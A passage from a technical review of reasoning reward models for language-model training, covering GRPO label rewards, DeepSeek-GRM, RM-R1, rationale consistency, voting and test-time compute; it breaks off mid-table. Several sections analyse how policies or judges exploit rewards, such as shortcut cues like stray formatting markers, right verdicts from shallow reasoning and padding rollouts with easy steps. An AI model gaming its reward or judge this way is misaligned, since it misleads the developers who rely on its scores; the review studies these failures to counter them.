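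Agrawal and colleagues report average improvements over ordinary GRPO of about 20% for a policy with 1.5 billion parameters and 12% for one with 7 billion. These are averages of relative gains, which small test sets inflate. On AIME, a set of 30 competition problems, the larger policy's 50% gain is one extra correct answer. The average score across the six benchmarks rose by 3.0 percentage points for the smaller policy and 1.6 for the larger.

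The gate seems to matter more than how the reward uses the step scores. With the product of the step scores as the reward on every problem, the smaller policy's accuracy on MATH-500 was 14.2%, compared with 39.8% for ordinary GRPO. When the gate was added to the same product reward, the policy reached 39.6%, and its average over the six benchmarks was only about a point below the full method's.

Standardising the sums also gives some protection against a policy that learns to exploit the judge, because a habit that raises all the sums for a problem by the same amount doesn't change the advantages. But if step scores are never negative, adding an easy step to the end of a rollout raises the sum for every earlier step, which raises that rollout's advantages relative to those of shorter rollouts.

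## How reasoning reward models are trained

TIPS learns to check steps from a reward based only on its final verdict, and researchers train most reasoning reward models in much the same way. They treat the judge as a policy that reads a question and two answers, writes an evaluation and names the better answer. A program then sets the reward by comparing that choice with a label supplied beforehand by people, another model or an answer key, without grading the evaluation itself.

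This gives developers something close to an automatic checker for tasks that don't have one. A program can easily check whether the judge picked the explanation of the blood-pressure tablets that a doctor preferred, even though no program can tell which of the two explanations is better.

### The reward for matching a label

Chen and colleagues used the simplest version of this reward for RM-R1. If $l$ is the label and $\hat l$ is the judge's choice, the reward is

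$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat l = l \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The judge in *CompassJudger-2* (2025) gets a reward of 0 instead of −1 when its judgment doesn't match the label. The two rules are equivalent under GRPO because the algorithm standardises rewards within each group. Under either rule, if three of four judgments on the same pair match the label, each of the three gets an advantage of +0.58 and the fourth gets −1.73.

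DeepSeek-GRM scores answers instead of naming a winner, so Liu and colleagues adapted the rule. The reward is 1 if the answer labelled best gets a strictly higher score than every other answer, and −1 otherwise. A tie counts as a mistake, so a judgment like the one that gave both number-sequence programs an 8 would earn −1. When there is only one answer, the model scores it 0 or 1 and has to match the label exactly.

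The reward does not depend on the size of the gap between scores. Scores of 9 and 8 get the same reward as scores of 10 and 1, so training does not encourage the judge to show how sure it is. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) argues for training judges whose scores do show this, so that about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are correct.

### Self-Principled Critique Tuning

Liu and colleagues call their method Self-Principled Critique Tuning because the model learns to write its own criteria, or principles, along with the critique. The model first learns to imitate judgments from a larger model, DeepSeek-V2.5, which judged each set of answers three times. The team threw out every judgment whose scores disagreed with the label, as well as questions that DeepSeek-V2.5 judged correctly all three times, because they were too easy.

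DeepSeek-V2.5 failed all three attempts on some questions, so there was no correct judgment to imitate. The team used hinted sampling for these questions, revealing in the prompt which answer the label favoured. The model then judged each question once, and the team kept the judgment if its scores agreed with the label.

A model that has been told which answer is better doesn't have to work it out. Liu and colleagues noticed that hinted critiques sometimes took shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks. For a coding question, a critique might call the favoured program correct without calculating any of its output. The filter can't catch this because it checks only the scores, which the model can get right by using the hint.

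The team kept about 186,000 judgments, mixed them with 1.07 million general instruction examples, and trained the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model to imitate them all. They then trained it on 237,000 examples with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compared four judgments of the same question at a time. Before this stage, the team removed questions that a small DeepSeek model had judged correctly all three times, because the model being trained learns nothing from GRPO when every judgment earns the same reward.

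Many developers add a reward for correct formatting, so that a program can find the verdict. Liu and colleagues relied on a stronger KL penalty instead, which holds the judge close to the model it started from. They tried coefficients of 0, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.08, and the largest was the most stable. With too small a coefficient, the judge tended to collapse on some kinds of question, such as ordinary chat and harmlessness, and became biased towards others. (RM-R1's coefficient was only 0.001, so the right value seems to depend heavily on the model and data.)

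The team tested what each stage contributes by training versions without it. The overall score below averages results on RewardBench, RMB and two parts of PPE.

| Training | Overall score |
|---|---|
| General instruction data only | 66.1 |
| General data, then reinforcement learning | 68.7 |
| General data and filtered judgments, no reinforcement learning | 68.8 |
| Full method | 69.9 |

Online training, in which the model learns from its own fresh judgments, raised the score from 66.1 to 68.7, and Liu and colleagues rightly take this as evidence that it is important. But imitating filtered judgments helped just as much, and adding the second stage to either one gained only about another point. The general instruction data mattered more than both, since without it the version trained by imitation alone fell from 68.8 to 63.3.

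The same tests suggest that hinted judgments are less useful for training than those the model reached unaided. The score fell to 68.0 when the hinted judgments were left out of the imitation stage, and to 67.4 when the unhinted ones were. The team thinks the shortcuts may be the reason but didn't test this directly.

Reinforcement learning helped most on the reasoning part of RewardBench, where accuracy rose from 79.2% to 83.8% and the judgments grew longer. On the part of PPE with checkable answers, accuracy rose only from 59.6% to 59.8%. The overall gain also depends on how the model generates text. The scores in the table come from greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. With random sampling, a single judgment scored 67.8 before reinforcement learning and 67.9 after it, but the gap was larger when several judgments were combined by voting.

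Training on mathematics can apparently make a judge more careful on other subjects, which is encouraging for tasks that no program can check. Part of the training data consisted of pairs of mathematics solutions that a program had labelled using the answer key. When the team removed all these pairs and retrained, accuracy on difficult conversations fell from 78.3% to 70.4%, while accuracy on reasoning fell by only 1.3 points. A smaller DeepSeek-GRM lost almost 11 points on difficult conversations. The mathematics didn't help everywhere, as accuracy on easy conversations was 2 points higher without it.

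### RM-R1: learning from stronger judges first

Chen and colleagues began with distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's output. Anthropic's Claude-3.7-Sonnet wrote evaluations for about 8,700 pairs of answers, roughly 12% of the training data. About a quarter of these evaluations picked the wrong answer, mostly on the harder chat questions. The researchers gave each faulty evaluation and the correct choice to OpenAI's o3, which wrote a new evaluation reaching that choice.

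This correction step closely resembles hinted sampling, since o3 had the verdict before it started writing. It may have produced the same shortcuts, but Chen and colleagues didn't check for them.

After distillation, the model was trained with reinforcement learning on 64,000 more pairs, and it judged each pair seven times. The versions of RM-R1 built on the smaller DeepSeek-R1 models skipped distillation because those models had already learned from 800,000 examples of DeepSeek-R1's output.

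The researchers tested the parts of the recipe on RewardBench with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. All figures are percentages:

| Training | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 | 89.5 |
| The same, with rubrics | 93.0 | 82.5 | 90.8 | 94.2 | 90.1 |
| The same, with rubrics and task classification | 92.3 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 | 90.8 |
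| Distillation first, then all of the above (RM-R1) | 95.3 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 91.4 |

Reinforcement learning accounts for 3.7 of the 5.6 points gained in Chen and colleagues' work, while rubrics, task classification and distillation add 0.6 or 0.7 each. The researchers' conclusion that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient therefore understates its contribution.

The gain from distillation comes almost entirely from the easy Chat category, where it amounts to about 11 of the 358 pairs. Reinforcement learning without distillation had made the model worse there, and distillation brought it nearly back to where it started. Accuracy on reasoning fell by about a point with distillation. The comparison isn't quite clean, because the runs without distillation also got a reward for correct formatting and RM-R1 did not, but the researchers found no significant difference when they added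 a format reward to the final recipe.

The training runs give stronger evidence for distillation. The researchers compared reinforcement learning on a 14-billion-parameter model with and without it. Without distillation, the evaluations grew steadily longer as the model learned to reason, but the reward dropped sharply near the end, possibly because of overfitting. With distillation, the model wrote long evaluations from the start, then shorter ones, then longer ones again, and the reward rose smoothly. A version without distillation also produced the sickle-cell judgment with no criterion for accuracy. The researchers think that weaker models rarely find good criteria by trial and error, so reinforcement learning has few good examples to reinforce.

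They also give a short argument for not stopping after distillation. Suppose a judge can rely on a sound reason or on a shortcut, such as preferring the longer answer. Let $D$ be the event that the two point to different verdicts. Some evaluations are good enough to keep for imitation ($H$) and the rest are not ($L$), so

$$\Pr(D) = \Pr(H)\Pr(D\mid H) + \Pr(L)\Pr(D\mid L)$$

If a shortcut conflicts with the sound reason more often in bad evaluations than in good ones, keeping only the good ones leaves too few conflicts in the training data. Suppose 75% of evaluations are good enough to keep, and the conflict occurs in 5% of those and 40% of the rest. About 14% of all evaluations then contain a conflict, but a model trained to imitate the kept ones can do well by learning the shortcut, because only 5% of its examples contain one. In reinforcement learning, the judge also produces bad evaluations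 and receives a reward of −1 for them.

This works only if the training data includes pairs where the sound reason and the unsound one point to different answers, and the labels match the sound one. Chen and colleagues found that in about 30% of Skywork Reward Preference, a popular collection of preference data, every rejected answer contained a stray formatting marker and no accepted answer did. A judge could have earned +1 on all these pairs by looking for the marker, whatever it wrote in its evaluation. The researchers removed that part before training. DeepSeek-GRM's training data drew on the same collection.

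### One model as both policy and judge

DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1 are separate models used only for judging. The DeepSeek team has also used the model being trained as its own judge. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek-V3 scored 87.0% as a judge on RewardBench, or 89.6% with a majority vote over six judgments. The team then used the model, with voting, to give feedback on its own answers to open-ended questions.

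*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes further and trains the judging too. Rule-based checks and test cases still supply the reward where they can. For tasks that are hard to verify, it replaces scalar reward models with rubric-guided training data and a generative reward model that evaluates the policy's attempts. The policy network itself serves as this reward model, so the same weights write an answer and then evaluate it, and reinforcement learning improves both skills together.

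All this happens while the team trains specialist models for different domains. The team then trains one final model to match the word probabilities of more than ten specialists on text that the final model writes. The judge's verdicts affect the released model only through the specialists.

The team describes the scoring as highly robust and reports better performance with only a small, diverse set of human annotations. It describes the reward model in a single paragraph and doesn't report the judge's accuracy, compare it with a separate judge, or specify what reward it receives. Agreement with the human annotations is the most likely guess, since they are the only outside evidence the team mentions.

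The design has several advantages. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token, so it probably stores far more knowledge than a judge with 27 or 32 billion. The judge should also get better at a subject as the policy does. Finally, the team doesn't have to build and run another model.

The drawback is that the policy and the judge are likely to share errors. If the network has wrongly learned that patients can skip blood-pressure tablets on days when they feel well, it may give that advice and then approve it. A separate judge could have learned the same falsehood, but shared weights make this much more likely. The human annotations can correct such errors only where they cover them, so a small set seems less of an advantage. The judge also changes with every update to the policy, so a rising average score may mean that the answers have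 improved or that the judge has become more lenient.

### Right verdicts from wrong reasoning

The average reward of a judge trained on verdicts depends on one quantity, the probability that its verdict matches the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = 2\Pr(\hat l = l) - 1$$

The reward doesn't depend on the written reasoning. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Judging the Justification* that two judges that are right equally often earn the same reward, even if one reasons well and the other badly. Likewise, if three out of four judgments pick the right answer, one based on a fact check and two based on layout, GRPO makes all three more likely by the same amount.

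The problem is worse for judges than for policies that solve mathematics problems, because a faulty derivation rarely produces the right answer, whereas a baseless choice between two answers is right half the time. Over many pairs, careful reasoning should still earn more reward because it is right more often. But relying on a superficial cue that agrees with the labels 70% of the time also earns a positive reward on average, and the model may learn to use the cue long before it learns to check facts.

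Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, give an example. A user asks for advertisements for something called Tips, with the message "play your game in advance" and a limit of 100 characters. The human expert preferred answer B and gave four reasons:

- answer A never mentions the name Tips
- A uses hashtags, which don't suit an advertisement
- A goes over the limit
- B leaves out the idea of playing in advance, which counts against it

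OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both picked B. The larger model, o3, identified the missing name, the length and the missing idea, but o3-mini identified none of the expert's four reasons. It praised B for its emoji, its clear labels and its heading, which described the ads as under 100 characters, evidently without checking that they were.

To measure this more widely, the researchers took human explanations of preferences in chat, code, science and multilingual tasks, and had a model split each explanation into separate reasons. They asked 19 models to judge the same pairs of answers and list their five main reasons. Another model matched the two lists, using each reason at most once. Rationale consistency is the average share of the human reasons that a judge recovers. The best models reached only about 0.4, and o3-mini scored almost 50% lower than o3, although its verdicts were similarly accurate.

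Wang and colleagues call this "deceptive alignment", a term that usually means a model is hiding its real goals from its developers. The results here suggest only shallow judging. A score of 0.4 can also overstate the problem, because a judge may have good reasons that the annotator didn't write down, and five reasons can't cover a human list of seven. The gap between o3 and o3-mini is better evidence, because both were scored against the same lists.

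More worryingly, training on verdicts alone made rationale consistency fall, which fits what Chen, Zhao and colleagues found for verdicts on individual criteria. To counter the fall, Wang and colleagues multiplied the usual reward (1 for a right verdict, 0 for a wrong one) by a score for the reasons:

$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} \times \frac{1}{|R_h|}\sum_{k} P@k \cdot \mathbb{I}(k)$$

Here $|R_h|$ is the number of human reasons, $\mathbb{I}(k)$ is 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason matches one of them and 0 otherwise, and $P@k$ is the share of its first $k$ reasons that match. The judge gets no reward if its verdict is wrong. Suppose its verdict is right, there are four human reasons, and the judge's first and third reasons match. Its reward is $(1 + 2/3)/4$, or 0.42. If its third and fourth reasons match instead, the reward is $(1/3 + 1/2)/4$, or 0.21, so the judge gets a higher reward for putting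 the important reasons first.

With this reward, rationale consistency rose from 25% to 37%. The judge scored 87.1% on RM-Bench and 82.0% on JudgeBench, 3 and 7 points higher than with the verdict-only reward. Better reasoning therefore seems to improve the verdicts too. However, someone has to write down the reasons for every training example.

Sun and colleagues tried to avoid using human explanations. Their method, DeCert, uses models to test whether the claims in an evaluation are supported, whether it covers the issues that matter, and whether the verdict follows from the comparison. The overall score is the geometric mean of the three scores, so a very low score on any one test sharply lowers it.

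The third test subtracts the weight of the criteria against the chosen answer from the weight of those for it. This would catch the cryptocurrency judgment, in which DeepSeek-GRM's verdict contradicted its own analysis. DeepSeek-GRM chose the first answer, which it had rated stronger on criteria carrying 35% of the weight and weaker on criteria carrying 45%. Counting each preference at full strength, the support is $0.35-0.45=-0.10$, which the method rescales to $(1-0.10)/2=0.45$. A score below 0.5 means that the analysis doesn't guarantee the verdict. If an evaluation leaves out a criterion, the test assumes the worst case for the chosen answer instead of counting the omission as a tie.

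For each question, Sun and colleagues sampled eight judgments and trained the judge to prefer the best over the worst. They ranked every judgment with a correct verdict above those with a wrong one. When all eight verdicts were correct, they paired the best-justified judgment with the worst-justified one. Such a question would provide no training signal for GRPO with a verdict-only reward, and Liu and colleagues would have discarded it as too easy.

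An 8-billion-parameter judge trained this way scored 76.2% on RM-Bench, compared with 73.5% for a version trained on verdicts alone. On JudgeBench, counting only verdicts that stayed right when the two answers swapped places, it scored 52.0%, compared with 48.3%. Some of the gain may come from having more usable training pairs, since about 3,000 of the 8,000 pairs came from questions where every verdict was right. The models that check the evaluations can also make mistakes, and the judge may learn to write evaluations that pass their checks without being sound. Developers have tried a meta reward model, a second judge that scores the first one's evaluations, for mathematical proofs, but it has the same limitation.

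### What the labels pass on

Even a judge that reasons well learns to agree with its labels, and some of those are wrong. Liu and colleagues relabelled part of one public dataset, UltraFeedback, because of its poor quality. Among DeepSeek-GRM's errors, they found a few cases in which their own annotators disagreed with the benchmark's label. The cryptocurrency pair may also be mislabelled. Training on it would give the judge +1 for preferring the answer with unsourced prices and −1 for preferring the one in which the assistant admits it has no live data.

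Random mistakes do limited harm. If a judge picks the truly better answer with probability $a$, and each label is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$ independently of the judge, the average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = (2a-1)(1-2\varepsilon)$$

If 20% of the labels are wrong, a perfect judge gets an average reward of 0.6 instead of 1. But as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, a more accurate judge still gets a higher average reward, so training moves the judge toward greater accuracy.

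Labelling mistakes that follow a pattern are worse than random ones. Suppose doctors label pairs of explanations for patients, and in 20% of pairs they choose the more technical one even though patients would understand the other better. A judge that always picks the explanation that serves patients best gets an average reward of 0.6, but one that learns the doctors' preference for technical explanations can average 1, so training favours the second judge.

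In mathematics, anyone can correct a wrong label by reworking the problem. Liu and colleagues could label single answers as right or wrong only for questions with checkable answers, so for other questions DeepSeek-GRM learned from the preferences of people and other AI models. For the two explanations of the tablets, the doctors' choice may be the only record of which was better. If other doctors with the same taste label the test set, the judge that copied the first doctors' taste will also score higher on the test.

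## What more computation at judging time buys

A developer can make a trained judge more accurate by using more computation for each verdict. The developer can run the judge many times on the same answers and combine the results by voting, or have it write one longer judgment.

Neither method works for a scalar reward model. It has no written reasoning to extend, and it calculates its score directly from the text, so the same answer gets the same score every time. If it scores an explanation of the blood-pressure tablets at 2.0, the average of 32 runs is also 2.0. A generative judge's score can change from run to run.

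A judge that writes out its reasoning doesn't always gain much from extra runs. Liu and colleagues tested CLoud, a hybrid that writes a critique and then calculates a number from it. The critiques changed a lot between runs but the numbers hardly did, and voting over eight runs raised CLoud's overall score only from 68.5 to 68.8.

### Adding up the scores

DeepSeek-GRM gives each answer a score from 1 to 10, so voting is just addition. If answer $i$ gets the score $S_{i,j}$ in judgment $j$, its final score after $k$ judgments is

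$$S_i^* = \sum_{j=1}^{k} S_{i,j}$$

A program shuffles the answers before each judgment, so no answer benefits from always coming first. Suppose the judge scores two explanations of the tablets, A and B, four times. The last column shows a meta reward model's score for each judgment.

| Judgment | A | B | Meta reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 0.8 |
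| 4 | 7 | 8 | 0.4 |
| Sum of all four | 26 | 29 | |
| Sum of judgments 1 and 3 | 15 | 12 | |

With plain voting, B wins 29 to 26, although each explanation scores higher in two of the four judgments. Judgment 2 decides the result because it has the widest gap. This is a little worrying, because DeepSeek-GRM's training never encouraged it to give wider gaps when it was more confident. However, summing the scores can separate answers that tie in a single judgment, because four judgments allow totals from 4 to 40.

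If the meta reward model discards the worse half of the judgments, judgments 1 and 3 remain, and A wins 15 to 12. Perhaps judgment 2 marked A down for leaving out side effects that A does cover.

Liu and colleagues built their meta reward model from the same 27-billion-parameter Gemma model as the judge, but made it scalar. They trained it on sampled judgments, labelling each one right or wrong by the same rule they used to train the judge. The labels don't record whether the critique was sound. The meta reward model may therefore reject a judgment because the critique contains a false claim, or only because the verdict looks unlikely.

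Another way to get finer scores takes less computation. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) average the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge gives it. If the judge gives 60% to a score of 8 and 40% to a 9, the result is 8.4. They tested this with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on pairs of attempts at Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for AI agents. An ordinary judge gave both attempts the same score in 27% of comparisons. Using the 20 most likely scores instead of only the top one raised accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%. But these probabilities come after the judge has written its analysis, so we can't tell from them whether a second analysis would have gone differently.

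### What DeepSeek-GRM gained

These are DeepSeek-GRM's overall scores, averaged over RewardBench, RMB and the two parts of PPE:

| Judgments | Plain voting | Voting on the half that the meta reward model prefers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9 | |
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

The gains from plain voting shrink quickly. The first seven extra judgments add 2.7 points, and the next 24 add only 0.4. A single judgment with greedy decoding scores 69.9, so two of the first 2.7 points only make up for what the judge lost by sampling at random. Compared with one greedy judgment, 32 votes add 1.1 points.

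Using the meta reward model helps more than adding votes, since eight judgments with it beat 32 without it. Keeping only the judgment it rates highest out of 32 gives a score of 71.5, while keeping the top eight gives 72.7, so most of the benefit comes from combining filtering with voting.

The gains also depend on the benchmark. Compared with one greedy judgment, 32 plain votes raised accuracy on RewardBench from 86.0% to 88.5%. Accuracy stayed at 69.0% on RMB and rose only from 64.7% to 65.3% on the human preferences in PPE. Of these tests, these two are the closest to work that no program can check. With the meta reward model, accuracy reached 70.3% on RMB and 67.2% on the PPE preferences.

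On the part of PPE with checkable answers, 32 votes raised accuracy from 59.8% to 60.4%, and the meta reward model raised it to 63.2%. The same judge had reached 91.6% when it could see the correct answer, and repeating a judgment doesn't supply that knowledge if the judge lacks it.

Liu and colleagues suggest that voting helps because each sample brings new criteria, which together cover more points of view, but their tests only weakly support this. Without the step that writes criteria, eight votes still added 0.5 points to the greedy score, compared with 0.7 for the full model. Reinforcement learning seems to matter more. Eight votes added 1.5 points to a single sampled judgment before it and 2.7 after. A baseline judge they built on the same Gemma model, trained on all the data it could use, gained 0.6.

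### Compared with a larger judge

The team also trained larger judges and compared them on RewardBench. With plain voting over 32 judgments, the 27-billion-parameter model did about as well as a single greedy judgment from a 671-billion-parameter judge. With the meta reward model, it needed only eight judgments to do better.

This saves memory but not computation. The larger judge is built on DeepSeek-V3, which uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each word fragment, while Gemma uses all 27 billion. If the judgments are equally long, 32 from Gemma take about 23 times as much computation as one from the larger model. RewardBench is also the benchmark where voting helped most.

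In a smaller test, Liu and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 judge 300 RewardBench questions. Despite its long reasoning, it did worse than a 236-billion-parameter judge trained only to imitate filtered judgments. They conclude that long reasoning doesn't help much with general judging. The test is weak evidence, because with 300 questions the margin of error is about four points either way, and DeepSeek-R1 had no special training as a judge. RM-R1's best average came from a smaller model that was first trained on DeepSeek-R1's output and then as a judge.

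### One longer judgment

Chen and colleagues tested longer judgments by limiting the evaluations of a 14-billion-parameter model, trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, to 512, 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens. The model's average accuracy over RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB rose clearly with the limit.

Each limit, however, had its own judge, trained under that limit. The result therefore shows that a judge trained to reason at length does better than one trained to be brief, but not that a finished judge improves when a developer raises its limit.

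Khalifa and colleagues tested an already trained judge, ThinkPRM, by adding a phrase such as "Let's verify again" each time it finished checking a solution and having it continue. On 200 olympiad-level problems, its verdicts kept improving as the verification chains grew longer, and it ended up 15 F1 points ahead of a scalar process model built on the same base. The same base model without ThinkPRM's training got worse after 16,000 tokens, so longer checking seems to help only a judge that has learned to use it.

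Models that solve problems show the same decline. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) added the word "Wait" each time a small reasoning model was about to stop. On GSM8K, its accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as its reasoning grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000. The model's final answers became more varied as it went on. Some variety helps a model get away from a wrong first answer, but too much also leads it away from right ones. Within a 16,000-token limit, a majority vote over several independent attempts was up to 22% more accurate than one long attempt.

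For judging, the choice between several separate checks and one longer check matters less. Khalifa and colleagues compared two or four separate checks with one extended check of the same total length and found similar results, with a slight advantage for separate checks in some cases. Separate checks can also run at the same time, so the user waits less.

### Errors that every judgment shares

Suppose a judge picks the better of two answers in 70% of its judgments. If each judgment has an independent 70% chance of being right on every pair, a majority vote of nine is right 90% of the time. But if the judge always gets the same 70% of pairs right and the rest wrong, all nine judgments agree and accuracy stays at 70%. Voting lowers accuracy on pairs the judge usually gets wrong. If each judgment has a 40% chance of being right, a majority of nine is right 27% of the time.

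Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, measured how much of a judge's error is of each kind. They had two models write 128 solutions to each problem in mathematics, code and puzzles, then score their own solutions repeatedly. For a right solution and a wrong one, let $p$ be the probability that the wrong one scores at least as high. Then

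$$p = p^2 + p(1-p)$$

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. If the wrong solution comes out ahead half the time, both terms are 0.25. If it always comes out ahead, the variance is zero and the whole error is bias.

As the researchers used more computation to score answers repeatedly, variance generally kept falling, while bias fell at first and then levelled off. They estimate that bias makes up 91% to 99% of the ranking error as computation grows. With their best method, the chosen solution was still right 14.3 percentage points less often, on average, than a perfect judge's choice would have been. The models judged their own work, as DeepSeek-V4 does. A separate judge might share fewer of the policy's errors.

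Using judges from different companies helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. If $k$ judges make errors with an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, they are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

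independent votes. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth $9/4.13$, or 2.2. However many such judges a developer adds, the total can't exceed $1/0.391$, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened on fewer than one. The panel scored 72.0%, and its best member alone scored 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, though without labels nobody would know which judge was best. Some of the judges' errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, since the 100 people often disagreed too. But the panel was worth only about two independent votes on RewardBench as well, so shared errors aren't limited to this task.

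Better models may not solve it either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study, found that more accurate models share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer.

The same thing happens with verdicts on single rubric criteria. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looks at 84 cases in which a cheaper kind of judge was confident and wrong. Three language models repeated its mistake in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with an expected 121. The physicians had been unanimous in all twelve of the cases that came from HealthBench.

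Changing what the judge sees or looks for can reduce errors that repeated judging does not. Buvanesh and colleagues found less bias when the judge scored several solutions side by side than when it scored each one alone. With random groups of four, the best accuracy in mathematics and puzzles was 2 to 7 points higher than with the strongest alternative. Groups of eight increased the bias on programming problems, perhaps because the judge had too much to compare at once.

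Kwok and colleagues found that repeating one evaluation sixteen times raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.4%. Evaluations on three different criteria were between 75.2% and 76.4% accurate individually and 78.3% accurate when combined, so combining criteria worked at least as well as repeating one evaluation sixteen times.

### What the extra computation costs

Many comparisons between judges and simpler methods leave out the cost of judging. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, included it. They compared a generative verifier with a majority vote over the final answers, which needs no judge at all. If a model writes $S$ solutions, checks each one $V$ times, and each check is $\lambda$ times as long as a solution, the total cost is proportional to

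$$C = S(1+\lambda V)$$

Their trained verifiers had $\lambda = 2$. Four solutions with 32 checks each therefore cost as much as 260 solutions without checks.

With the same number of solutions, the verifier beat the majority vote. With the same amount of computation, the majority vote was better until the budget became large. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH, the verifier needed 8 times as much computation to match the majority vote, and 128 times as much to beat its best result by 3.8%. The pattern was similar elsewhere:

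| Model and test | Computation needed to match the majority vote | Computation for the reported gain | Gain over the best majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion, MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Llama, 8 billion, AIME 2024 | 16× | 256× | Nearly double |
| Qwen, 7 billion, MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama, 70 billion, MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| QwQ, 32 billion, AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |

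The gains are uncertain because the tests were small. The MATH sample had 128 problems, so 3.8% is at most five of them. The verifier was most useful on hard problems, where the right answer may appear only once or twice among many wrong ones and lose a majority vote. An untrained verifier needed up to 16 times as much computation to match a trained one.

With a larger compute budget $C$, a developer should sample more solutions and check each one more often, but the number of solutions should grow faster. In the experiments with the small Llama model, the best number of solutions grew as $C^{0.57}$ and the best number of checks per solution as $C^{0.39}$. With 16 times the budget, a developer would sample about five times as many solutions and check each one about three times as often.

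Majority voting works for mathematics because many solutions end in the same short answer, which a program can count. It can't be used for essays or advice, because a policy that writes 128 explanations of the blood-pressure tablets produces 128 different texts. A developer can still take a vote over a judge's verdicts, because "A is better" is short even when A is long. For essays and advice, the alternatives to repeated judging are a single judgment or a scalar model, so the eightfold difference in computation in Singhi and colleagues' comparison doesn't apply. But the benefit of repeated judging is also less certain, given how little plain voting did for DeepSeek-GRM on everyday questions.

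The extra computation is the most serious problem in reinforcement learning, where every rollout needs a score. The rubric system of Bhattarai and colleagues made 2,048 calls to its judge in each training step. Voting over eight judgments instead of using one would raise that to 16,384.

### Judges that reason only when unsure

Some judges from 2026 save computation by reasoning only about difficult cases. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, trained one model to judge in two ways. It compares two answers and gives a quick verdict, A or B, as its first word. If that verdict seems uncertain, a program adds the word "tie" to the prompt, and the model writes out its reasoning before giving a new verdict.

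The program uses two measures of confidence. The first is the gap between the probabilities of the two verdicts:

$$C^I = |P(A) - P(B)|$$

If A has a probability of 0.95 and B has 0.04, the gap is 0.91. If the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.40, the gap is 0.15. The second measure drops when the model gives noticeable probability to words other than A and B, which suggests that it hasn't settled on either. The model reasons only if both measures fall below their thresholds. Each threshold is the measure's average for correct quick verdicts in the training data.

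Results for the 8-billion-parameter version, in percent:

| When the judge reasons | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 87.5 | 80.3 | 65.1 | 77.6 |
| Only when unsure | 92.0 | 87.9 | 73.0 | 84.3 |
| Always | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 | 84.2 |

A judge that reasoned only when unsure was as accurate as one that always reasoned, with 22.5% fewer tokens and 27.1% less waiting time. Most of the saving came from easy cases. The judge used 39.1% fewer tokens on RewardBench but only 6.2% fewer on JudgeBench, where it had to reason about nearly every case.

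Reasoning can also turn a right verdict into a wrong one. On JudgeBench's 700 pairs, it corrected 180 wrong quick verdicts and made 127 right ones wrong. A better rule for choosing between the quick verdict and the reasoned one could therefore improve accuracy as well as save computation.

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reason Only When Needed*, use agreement as the signal instead. Their model, E-GRM, gives five quick answers and stops if at least four agree. Otherwise it writes several longer attempts, and a small scoring model picks the best. On MATH, 58% of problems needed no long reasoning. E-GRM used about a third less computation than a version that always reasons (15.7 trillion operations against 23.4) and was more accurate (78.4% against 75.2%). In this test the model was solving problems rather than judging answers, so the result is only indirect evidence about judges.

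Both methods treat confidence or agreement as a sign that the verdict is right, but a judge that makes the same error every time shows the same confidence or agreement. Wu and colleagues' judge settled 5,687 of 14,632 cases without reasoning and got 214 of them wrong. Reasoning would have corrected only 64 of those. That is a small loss on these benchmarks, but counting it required the correct labels. If a judge has learned that patients can skip their tablets on days when they feel well, its quick verdict may favour the explanation that gives this advice, with high confidence, and the program will not have it reason further.

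## How reasoning judges compare with outcome-only reward models

A developer choosing a reward model has to decide whether it should write out its reasoning before the verdict and whether to judge each step or only the whole solution. Published models often differ in both respects, as well as in size and training data, so a higher benchmark score rarely shows which choice helped. The most useful comparisons use the same base model and training data.

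### Written reasoning against a direct score

Liu and colleagues made such a comparison at DeepSeek. Besides DeepSeek-GRM, they trained an ordinary Bradley-Terry scalar model on the same Gemma base, with all the data it could use. They did the same for a scalar model that compares answers in pairs and for the hybrid CLoud. The results are percentages:

| Judge | RewardBench | PPE, human preferences | PPE, checkable answers | RMB | Overall |
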